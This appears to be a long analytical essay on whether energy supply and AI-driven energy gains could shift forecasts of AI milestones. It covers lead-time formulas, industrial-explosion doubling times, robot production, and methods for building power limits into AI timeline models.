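If every AI company made a 0.7% gain like Google's, it would free up 0.3–0.4 GW of the 46–57 GW that AI data centres could draw worldwide in late 2026. That is as much as a mid-sized gas plant produces, without anyone having to build one. But chips' computing per watt has been improving by about 40% a year, so a 0.7% gain equals roughly eight days of progress. AI systems would have to find many such gains every year to change a power forecast noticeably. Companies also tend to use the savings for more computing, so their electricity demand may not fall.

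AI's help with algorithms probably has a much larger effect than 0.7%, since METR attributed most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI. But timeline models already include better algorithms in effective compute, so a modeller who also added them to the energy supply would count them twice.

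## Whether AI-driven energy gains could arrive in time

More capable AI might do much more for energy supply than AI has done so far. But energy feedback, in which AI progress leads to more power and that power leads to more AI progress, can bring a predicted milestone forward only if the added power speeds up AI before the predicted date. If better AI in 2028 leads to new power plants in 2033, those plants can't bring forward a milestone predicted for 2031.

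### The steps of the energy feedback

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | searching for materials and designs | making samples and testing how long they last |
| Engineering | design and simulation | building and testing prototypes |
| Permission | writing and checking documents | public comment and court cases |
| Factory capacity | planning production lines | building and equipping the factory |
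| Construction | scheduling and, later, robot labour | deliveries and work on site |
| Operation | control and maintenance | start-up tests |
| More computing | chip design | making the chips and training a model on them |

Some gains skip most of these steps. A better rule for assigning jobs to machines can go straight into a working data centre. Solar panels, batteries and gas engines already exist, while a new battery material or a fusion plant has to go through every step. The quickest way to get a lot more power is therefore to build more of what companies already sell, which depends mostly on permits, factories and construction.

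### What a partial speed-up saves

Let T be a project's normal lead time, s the share of that time spent on work that AI can speed up, and k how many times faster AI makes that work. The unaffected work still takes T × (1 − s), and the rest shrinks to T × s/k. Adding them gives:

new lead time = T × (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose a reactor project takes ten years, including four years of design and licensing, so s is 0.4. If AI makes design and licensing four times as fast, the project takes 10 × (0.6 + 0.1) = 7 years, and a reactor project started at the beginning of 2027 would open in 2034 instead of 2037. Making design and licensing a hundred times as fast would save only about one more year, because the rest of the project would still take six years.

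A fourfold speed-up is also well beyond what regulators are planning. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* describes shortening the expected length of reviews by at least 15%, with AI as one of several means. A 2025 executive order gives the agency 18 months to decide on applications, according to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025). Cutting 15% from an 18-month review saves less than three months.

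Suppose a solar and battery site takes two years, of which design and permits take six months. The same fourfold speed-up cuts this to 2 × (0.75 + 0.0625), or about 1.6 years, saving four and a half months. A site started at the beginning of 2027 would open in August 2028. If the chips and the building were ready by then, a 100-day training run on the new power would finish in late November.

The formula assumes that each step waits for the one before, so it gives the most time a project could save. A developer who orders a transformer with a three-year wait and applies for permits on the same day saves no time from faster permits.

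Speeding up construction would save much more. If robots also halved the reactor's six-year construction time, the project would take four years instead of seven. The solar site would take under 11 months.

### The industrial explosion

People who expect very large energy gains usually have in mind AI that does physical construction as well as paperwork. Forethought distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion: one in which AI improves only its own software, one in which it also designs better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion in which it automates chip production too. Extra electricity matters most in the full-stack case, where the number of chips keeps growing, though more computing per watt can partly substitute for it.

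Davidson and Hadshar, also at Forethought, describe an "industrial explosion" in which AI first directs human workers, and robots later replace them and build more robots, factories and power plants. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other to estimate how fast this could happen. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. If machines could do all the work, the economy could put most of its output into more machines. Binder finds that it could then double its physical output roughly every year, using 2017 production methods and no new technology.

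Electricity grows more slowly at first because power generation is already a large part of the economy and needs a lot of equipment, while the industries that make that equipment are small. The second part of Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, calculates how long utilities would take to double their output after full automation.

| Assumptions | First doubling | Second doubling |
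|---|---|---|
| Equipment runs as much as today, no construction delays | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Equipment runs around the clock, no delays | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Around the clock, half-year delay, half of output reinvested | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Around the clock, one-year delay, 30% reinvested | 6.7 years | over 3.3 years |

AI companies wouldn't need to wait for a full doubling. A tenth of average American generation is about 48 GW, as much as all the world's AI data centres could draw in late 2026 on the lower estimate. But growth would be slowest at the start, because the economy first has to make more machinery and metal.

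These figures could be wrong in either direction. In Binder's model, automation already works throughout the economy, and a planner directs investment towards growth from the first day. Real investors would take longer to start, and the first automated building crews would still be learning. On the other hand, companies would change their methods once they no longer needed human workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for this and puts the eventual doubling time at four to eight months.

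Solar power's record makes fast energy growth more plausible. World solar capacity doubled about every 2.6 years between 2011 and 2023, with ordinary workers and hardly any help from AI. The growth rate has since fallen. If the world keeps adding 600 GW a year, doubling today's 3,300 GW will take five and a half years.

Binder also considers an economy that runs entirely on electricity from solar panels and four-hour batteries. The growth rate in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* implies that this economy would double about every 18 months, compared with about 11 months for one that burns fossil fuels. A reader of the paper objected that four hours of storage isn't nearly enough to make solar power reliable. That is a good objection for data centres, which would need three and a half times as much storage to run through a 14-hour winter night. Building those extra batteries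 would use equipment and materials that the economy could otherwise use to grow.

### How soon robots could help

Binder's doubling times start when machines can do nearly all physical work, but manufacturers must first build those machines. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They consider production of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible, if robots become able to do most manual work and demand for them jumps at the end of 2027.

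Building new factories causes much of the delay. A robot factory could take six to nine months to build in China but usually takes two years or more in Western countries, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. The parts in shortest supply are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into enough force to move a limb. Even if every reducer now made went into humanoids, there would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year.

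Denain and Rivière also looked at how quickly wartime production has grown. During the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. The synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with enormous government spending. Denain and Rivière assume that humans run the whole expansion, so robots that build other robots could make growth faster than they estimate, but only after the first few waves of production.

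The first robots would also be in demand for plenty of other work, such as in warehouses and factories. They seem unlikely to speed up the construction of many power plants before the early 2030s, even if the software were ready in 2027.

### Scarce steps

Some object that a shortage of experiments would limit automated AI research. A similar objection applies to the whole economy, where the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti measured how much automation has contributed to American growth over the past 70 years, and used the results to simulate an economy that gradually automates both production and research. In their model, making most tasks almost free raises total output only slightly while people still do the other tasks slowly.

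Binder replies that the workers freed from automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. This is a good answer when labour is scarce, but extra workers can't shorten steps that take a fixed time, such as a two-year durability test. So the economy might eventually produce much more electricity and still take years to produce the first extra gigawatts, and a timeline model is sensitive to that delay.

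Long construction times would slow the explosion but wouldn't stop it. In Binder's calculation, capital for a new structure is tied up for an average of about half the construction time before it becomes useful. If construction takes four years, the average delay is about two years, which lengthens the economy's doubling time from about 11 months to 17.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises earlier projections by Davidson and others for using models in which extra capital never brings diminishing returns. Binder's model makes the same assumption for most industries, but he tests what happens as mines and oil wells get worse. If all of them needed five times as much equipment, the doubling time would again be about 17 months. If they needed 20 times as much, it would be over four years.

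Permits are harder to put into an economic model. Binder expects that if one state or country refuses automated industry, the build-out will move to another that allows it. xAI's move across the border to Mississippi was a small example, though opponents are challenging it in court. Dave predicts large savings from his proposal for AI-assisted nuclear reviews, but says it would need political will from government and commitment from industry. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) disputes the claim that AI-written licensing documents will safely speed up licensing. It also warns that AI companies that invest in their own nuclear suppliers may face conflicts of interest that weaken safety.

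A permit doesn't guarantee that a reactor will deliver power in time. By November 2026, X-energy's reactor permit had raised hopes for American nuclear power, but Young (2026) reports in *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* that costs are still high and some projects remain in trouble.

### From mathematics to hardware

AI systems solved long-standing open problems in mathematics in 2026, sooner than most people expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found nearly all of them too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. AI company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and only by a little. People who now say that AI can't do much for energy could also be underestimating it.

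However, a computer can check a formal mathematical proof quickly and cheaply, so an AI can try thousands of approaches, keep the ones that work and learn from them. Energy research mostly lacks such checks. A battery developer who wants to test a cell over 3,000 charges, at two a day, has to wait more than four years. Engineers can use harsher tests that finish sooner, but then they have to show that those tests predict ordinary wear. AI could help design the tests and run many at once without making any single one much shorter.

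Success in mathematics should therefore carry over best to problems with a trusted simulator, such as chip layouts, plasma control and grid-connection studies. New materials are a harder case because even identifying a sample can be difficult to automate, as the dispute over what the A-Lab's robots had made shows. The mathematics results are weak evidence either way for construction.

The industrial explosion doesn't depend on this kind of discovery, because it needs only machines that can do existing jobs. The results in mathematics strengthen the case for it mainly by making it more likely that AI that can do those jobs arrives soon. But faster AI progress leaves less time for power plants to affect the next milestone. If a milestone moves from 2032 to 2028 and a turbine still takes four years to arrive, the energy feedback has less effect on the milestone's date.

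### How much weight to give each argument

| Argument | Dates before about 2030 | Dates in the 2030s and later | Growth after AI automates research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up design and permits | almost none | modest | small |
| Robots shorten construction | none | some, from the early 2030s | large if growth takes more than about three years |
| Industrial explosion | none | none before AI can do nearly all work, large afterwards | small within two years, large after five |
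| AI solves problems with cheap checks | some for software, almost none for power | some, mainly for design | some, mainly for chips |
| Slow physical steps limit the gains | nearly decisive | strong | strong at first, weaker after the first doubling |

For dates before 2030, a modeller can set the energy feedback to zero with little loss of accuracy. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace human researchers in 2027, too soon for new power plants to matter. Even for a date in 2029, the solar example leaves time for only one round of sites that open a few months early. Small efficiency gains inside data centres arrive in time, but they increase computing per watt rather than the power supply.

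Suppose one run of a timeline model has AI replacing human researchers in 2036. In that run, AI still can't do all the research in 2035, so it probably can't run a fully automated economy either. A modeller who applied Binder's growth rates to the years before 2036 would be using a consequence of the milestone to bring the milestone forward. In those years, only weaker AI can help expand the energy supply, mostly by shortening lead times.

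The two examples suggest that this help could cut lead times by at most about 20% for a solar and battery site and 30% for a reactor. A single round of power that arrives four and a half months early can bring the date forward by at most that much, and by less if chips or algorithms matter too. The savings can add up when investors wait for one round to finish before starting the next. Energy feedback should get more weight in forecasts of later milestones, such as superintelligence, in runs where AI has already automated research but progress has then slowed.

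Once AI has automated research, how much energy matters depends on whether software can keep improving without more chips. If it can, a simple model by Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues cite, gives superintelligence in about a year, and almost any power plant ordered after that point would come too late. If it can't, the speed of construction will limit how fast AI improves.

The AI Futures Project leaves the automation of hardware research, hardware production and the wider economy out of its model, and its forecasters use their judgement to adjust for them. In December 2025 the model gave Lifland a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years. He raised this to 60%, largely because of the omission, but raised the chance within one year only from 26% to 30%. In August 2026 Halstead made a similar adjustment by capping the time in each simulation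 between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. Each simulation was equally likely to have a cap of two, five or ten years, or no cap.

Binder's results support a larger adjustment at three years than at one, but electricity can justify only part of Lifland's increase. Even with full automation from the first day, utilities would need more than two years to double their output, and about four with realistic construction delays. Most of the 17-point increase would have to come from better chips, or from power that AI companies outbid other customers for. These doubling times also make Halstead's two-year limit look too short for any simulation in which progress depends on new power plants, but the five- and ten-year limits leave time for at least one doubling.

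## How to put an energy forecast into a timeline model

A modeller can handle energy supply in four ways: leave it out, fold it into a general slowdown in computing growth, treat power as one of several limits and use whichever is smallest, or connect AI to a model of the whole energy system. The best choice depends mainly on how far off the milestone is.

### Leaving energy out

Many forecasts simply extend a past trend in AI ability. This is reasonable for a milestone in 2027, because the data centres that matter already exist or are under construction. The trend also reflects any delays power has caused so far. A power forecast would add several uncertain numbers and barely change the predicted date.

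A trend line doesn't show where growth has to stop. If the power of the world's AI data centres keeps growing about 1.9-fold a year from today's 46–57 GW, it will reach 600–740 GW in four years, more than the average output of all American power plants in 2023. A forecaster who arrives at a 2031 date without considering energy is assuming something like this growth, perhaps without noticing.

Some timeline forecasts leave out certain delays on purpose. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. A shortage of turbines is clearly a technical limit, but a county's moratorium on data centres is harder to classify. Anyone who uses a power forecast to adjust these dates has to decide whether to include delays from permits and local opposition.

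### Assuming a general slowdown

Growth in computing could slow for several reasons at once, and a modeller may not need to know which comes first. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one reason that applies to chip factories, data centres and power plants.

Another reason is that the leading companies can't increase their share of the world's AI chips forever. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15–20% of working AI computing at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and grow a third faster than the world, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the industry. Fourfold annual growth would then require the industry to more than double its spending each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

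Kwa's eight-parameter model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has a single path for computing and no energy term, but a modeller can still check that path against a power forecast. On Kwa's path, computing doubles in 2030. If computing per watt keeps rising about 40% a year, power has to grow 1.43-fold that year (2 ÷ 1.4). The path therefore already allows for a marked slowdown in power growth.

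A model that uses a single path can't show how a change in energy supply would affect its predicted date. If the United States approved 100 GW of new gas plants tomorrow, the date would stay the same until somebody redrew the path. Kwa chose his path to approximate the AI Futures Project's after 2030, so if the two models give similar dates, that may be partly because their inputs are similar. Halstead, one of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, calls its input paths "somewhat rough".

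### Taking the smallest of several limits

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of four inputs would allow in 2030.

| Input | Largest training run in 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power, with linked sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency here means the unavoidable delays within each training step, which limit how many steps fit into a run. Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible given all four limits. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

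This method shows which forecast deserves the most care. Another 10 GW can bring a milestone forward if power is the smallest limit, but not if chips are.

When a model's answer is the smallest of several limits, any error in that limit is an error in the answer. Epoch AI deliberately assumed that power supply wouldn't grow faster than utilities and analysts were forecasting, and American AI capacity probably passed Epoch's 2030 projection about four years early. A moderate error in the latency estimate would have made no difference, because the latency limit was well above the power limit.

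The method also goes wrong when people compare growth rates instead of amounts. A calculator from a Stanford course lists annual growth of 45% for chip production, 35% for networks, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy capacity. It uses the lowest figure as the growth rate for the supply of computing. But computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI. Computing can grow faster than energy capacity because AI companies can take electricity from other uses, and newer chips do more computing with each watt.

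A slow-growing input doesn't limit growth while there is a surplus of it. Suppose there is enough power for 20 GW of AI data centres but only enough chips to use 12 GW. If the power supply grows 15% a year and the power needed to run the available chips grows 45% a year, chips remain the tighter limit for more than two years.

### Connecting AI to a model of the energy system

The most ambitious approach is to model AI's electricity demand and the rest of the energy system together. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) did this for the United States in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* by adding AI to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which links the economy, energy, land use and emissions. In the model, AI data centres compete with other customers for electricity, and the power system responds to the extra demand.

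The study calculates AI's electricity use, E, from a simple equation:

E = S × γ

S is the number of operations AI performs in a year, and γ is the energy used per operation, including cooling and other overhead. GCAM calculates S from economic growth and the price of computing. The main scenario assumes that demand for AI rises by 2.5% when income rises by 1%, and falls by 0.7% when the price rises by 1%. These figures are the income and price elasticities of demand.

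With γ held constant, American AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, averages of 48 GW and 95 GW. Varying the price elasticity from −0.2 to −1.2 changed electricity demand by no more than 5%. Varying the income elasticity had a much larger effect. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), the workshop version, includes a chart showing demand 146% higher with an income elasticity of 3.5 and 56% lower with one of 1.6. Applying these changes to the 2050 figure gives a range from about 370 to 2,000 TWh.

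This kind of model is most useful for dates in the 2040s and beyond, when AI could be large enough to change electricity prices and what power companies build. It can also show how long efficiency gains need to last. Kim and colleagues found that the point at which rising demand outweighs these gains can shift by decades, depending on when the gains occur and how long they persist.

The study has serious limitations for AI timelines. It has no measure of AI ability, so it can't produce a date. It also leaves out local grid limits, the main reason power might run short before 2030.

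Computing also grows far too slowly in the model. Because γ is constant in the main scenario, operations can grow only as fast as electricity use. AI computing therefore only doubles between 2030 and 2050, or about 3.5% growth a year. In another scenario, efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, somewhat slower than the recent trend in chips. Electricity demand then falls so low that Kim and colleagues call the result implausible and treat the scenario as a stress test. The problem is more likely that the model includes too little growth in AI use.

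The study's energy per operation, γ, also looks wrong. At 7.7 × 10^−11 joules, it is about 18 times what Meta's Llama 3.1 training run used. Kim and colleagues doubled a figure from the literature to make total electricity use match observed statistics. The electricity totals can be reasonable even if the operation count is far too low, but a timeline model depends on the operation count.

### A procedure for dates from 2028 to 2035

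Using the smallest of several limits works best for milestones between about 2028 and 2035, because new power can arrive in time to affect these dates and forecast accuracy still varies a lot by source. The procedure has eight steps.

1. Choose the time range from the whole probability forecast, not just its median. In August 2026 Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Power built in the early 2030s could therefore affect the 20% of his forecast that falls between those dates, and the 20% that falls later.

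2. List the new supply by source and year, in gigawatts that will be available at the worst hour. The list might include promised grid connections, on-site engines and fuel cells, reactor restarts and uprates, and solar panels with batteries. Contracts for electricity from existing plants belong in step 4.

3. Correct each source for its past errors, and treat delays separately from cancellations. Suppose developers plan 10 GW a year and always finish 2 GW of it a year late. After five years, total supply is 2 GW below plan. A modeller who cut every year's additions by a fifth would put the shortfall at 10 GW.

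4. Apply the share of power that AI can win, and then the share that the leading company can win. If AI's total power grows 1.5-fold a year and one company's share grows by a third, that company's power still doubles each year. Starting from 15%, the company could keep this up for more than three years before reaching 40%, the highest share of chips that Epoch AI considered likely for one company. The company must also divide its computing between training and users. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 estimate that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, which could leave less for training.

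5. Convert power into computing using the operations per watt of the chips that companies will have installed. For a single training run, include the length of the run. If AI does much of the research in the timeline model, also estimate how much work the chips can do when running AI agents. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing, Epoch AI found.

6. Estimate how much computing the supply of chips and finance would allow, and keep the smallest limit for each year.

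7. Give every uncertain number a range, draw random values from the ranges thousands of times, and find the smallest limit within each draw. Using only the middle value of each range would give too high an answer. If power and chips each have an independent 50% chance of falling below some level, the smaller of the two falls below it 75% of the time.

8. Run the timeline model twice for each draw, with and without the power limit, and record the difference in dates.

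Finance probably won't be the smallest limit in the near term. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic secured over 1 GW of Google's AI chips, for which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt. Other companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for Anthropic that can supply 1.43 GW to computing hardware. Anthropic had announced this expansion when its annual revenue was below $9 billion.

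But Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent only $4.5 billion without that protection, and they charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. The finance limit should therefore include some chance that suppliers become less willing to share the risk.

The random draws should also reflect correlations between inputs. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI assumes a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power and growth in chip production, because large investments would probably raise both. It also lists a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power and the length of training runs, reasoning that companies short of power would train for longer. This implies a negative correlation, so anyone who reuses these figures should check the sign.

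The share of draws in which power is the smallest limit also quantifies the disagreement about power. That share would be more than half if CSIS is right and much smaller if Epoch AI is right.

### An illustrative delay

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year. Growth in power contributes a factor of 2.2, the historical rate EPRI gives for leading training runs. Everything else, mainly better chips and longer runs, contributes the remaining factor of 4 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 1.82.

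Now suppose that growth in power falls to 1.5-fold a year and nothing else changes:

new growth in computing = 1.5 × 1.82 = 2.73-fold a year

Because growth compounds, the right comparison is between logarithms:

log 2.73 ÷ log 4 = 0.72

Computing therefore grows 28% more slowly. Under the proportional rule from Whitfill and colleagues, AI progress slows by the same percentage. Progress that would have taken 36 months takes about 50 months (36 ÷ 0.72), a delay of 14 months.

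If there is a one-in-four chance of such a shortfall, the average delay is about 3.5 months. This average combines a 75% chance of no delay with a 25% chance of a delay of more than a year. Someone preparing for the milestone would find it more useful to know these two possibilities than the average.

The delay also depends on when the shortfall starts. If power stays on trend for the first year, the company makes 12 months of progress in that year. The remaining 24 months of progress take 33 months, so the total is 45 months and the delay is nine months.

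Other limits can also reduce the delay that power causes. Suppose a chip shortage would limit computing growth to what a 1.7-fold rise in power allows. The milestone would then take 44 months even with unlimited electricity, and the power shortage would add only five or six months.

### If software needs little extra computing

The proportional rule assumes that algorithms improve more slowly when growth in computing slows. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the delay is much shorter.

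Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year. Growth in effective compute combines this with growth in training compute, so the logarithms of the two rates add up:

on trend: ln 4 + ln 3.5 = 2.64

with the power shortage: ln 2.73 + ln 3.5 = 2.26

Progress is now only 14% slower, so the milestone is 42 months away instead of 36. The table compares this result with the results of other assumptions about software, all starting from the same 36 months.

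| Software progress during the shortage | Time needed | Delay | Average delay with a one-in-four chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows in proportion to computing | 50 months | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| Slows a little less, thanks to human researchers | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Stays at 3.5-fold a year | 42 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| Stays at tenfold a year | 40 months | 4 months | 1 month |
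| Makes extra computing unnecessary | 36 months | none | none |

The second row uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that human staff reduce the effect of a computing slowdown by about a tenth. The third row's estimate of 3.5-fold growth is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about twofold to 37-fold. Across that range, the delay would be three to eight months.

The last row is an extreme case. A company usually has to train a new model to benefit from better algorithms, and training takes computing power. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added this requirement to its timeline model, which lowered the estimated probability of very fast progress after automation.

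### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to count the same limit twice. In Kwa's path, annual growth in computing drops from 2.6-fold to twofold in 2030, a slowdown of about 27% in logarithmic terms, which is nearly the same as in the example. Applying both slowdowns would cut progress to 53% of its original pace and stretch 36 months to about 68, a delay of 32 months instead of 14. The historical growth rate of 2.2-fold a year also includes the usual delays in permits and construction, so only unusually bad delays should lower it.

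Modellers can also make a forecast look too certain by treating errors as independent when they are positively correlated. Suppose five sources of power should each supply 10 GW, with a standard deviation of 3 GW. If their errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 6.7 GW. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because every project needs the same transformers and electricians, the standard deviation of the total is 11.6 GW.

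Treating power and chip shortages as independent can overstate the risk that at least one occurs. If each has a 25% chance, the chance of at least one is 44% when they are independent, but only 25% when they always happen together.

Mixing different measures of capacity causes larger errors. 10 GW of combined-cycle gas plants and 10 GW of solar panels add up to 20 GW of nameplate capacity, but only 8.2 GW of accredited capacity under PJM's ratings for 2029/30. Demand forecasts have a similar problem. The GCAM study's 420 TWh for 2030 is an average of 48 GW, but data centres running at 60–80% of capacity would need 60–80 GW of capacity to consume that much.

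A forecast will exaggerate the delay if it assumes that companies do nothing about a shortage. After one year, the shortfall in the example leaves a company with about two-thirds of the power it expected. The company could still do the planned training by extending a 100-day run to 147 days. After another year of shortfall, the run would have to last 215 days, so this soon becomes impractical.

The company could also replace older chips. Nvidia's GB200 servers do about 1.5 times as many 8-bit operations per watt as its H100s, so replacing H100s would make up for roughly one year's shortfall. The trend already includes part of this gain through its chip improvements, so a modeller shouldn't count that part twice.

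Grid rules can prevent other responses. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* argues that the United States has a problem connecting data centers to the grid, not an energy shortage. When grid operators study a project, they don't account for its offer to cover its own power needs for short periods. If regulators changed this, a company could respond to a shortage much faster than past connection times suggest.

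A past error is a poor guide once its causes have changed. The IEA's latest forecast puts world solar capacity at roughly 6,300 GW at the end of 2031. Multiplying that by 3.9, the five-year error in the 2007 American edition, would mean adding over 4,000 GW a year, about seven times the amount added in 2024. That error dates from when solar was tiny, and annual additions have recently stopped rising. Even multiplying by 1.4, the error in the 2016 edition, would mean adding about 1,100 GW a year, so that correction may also be too large.
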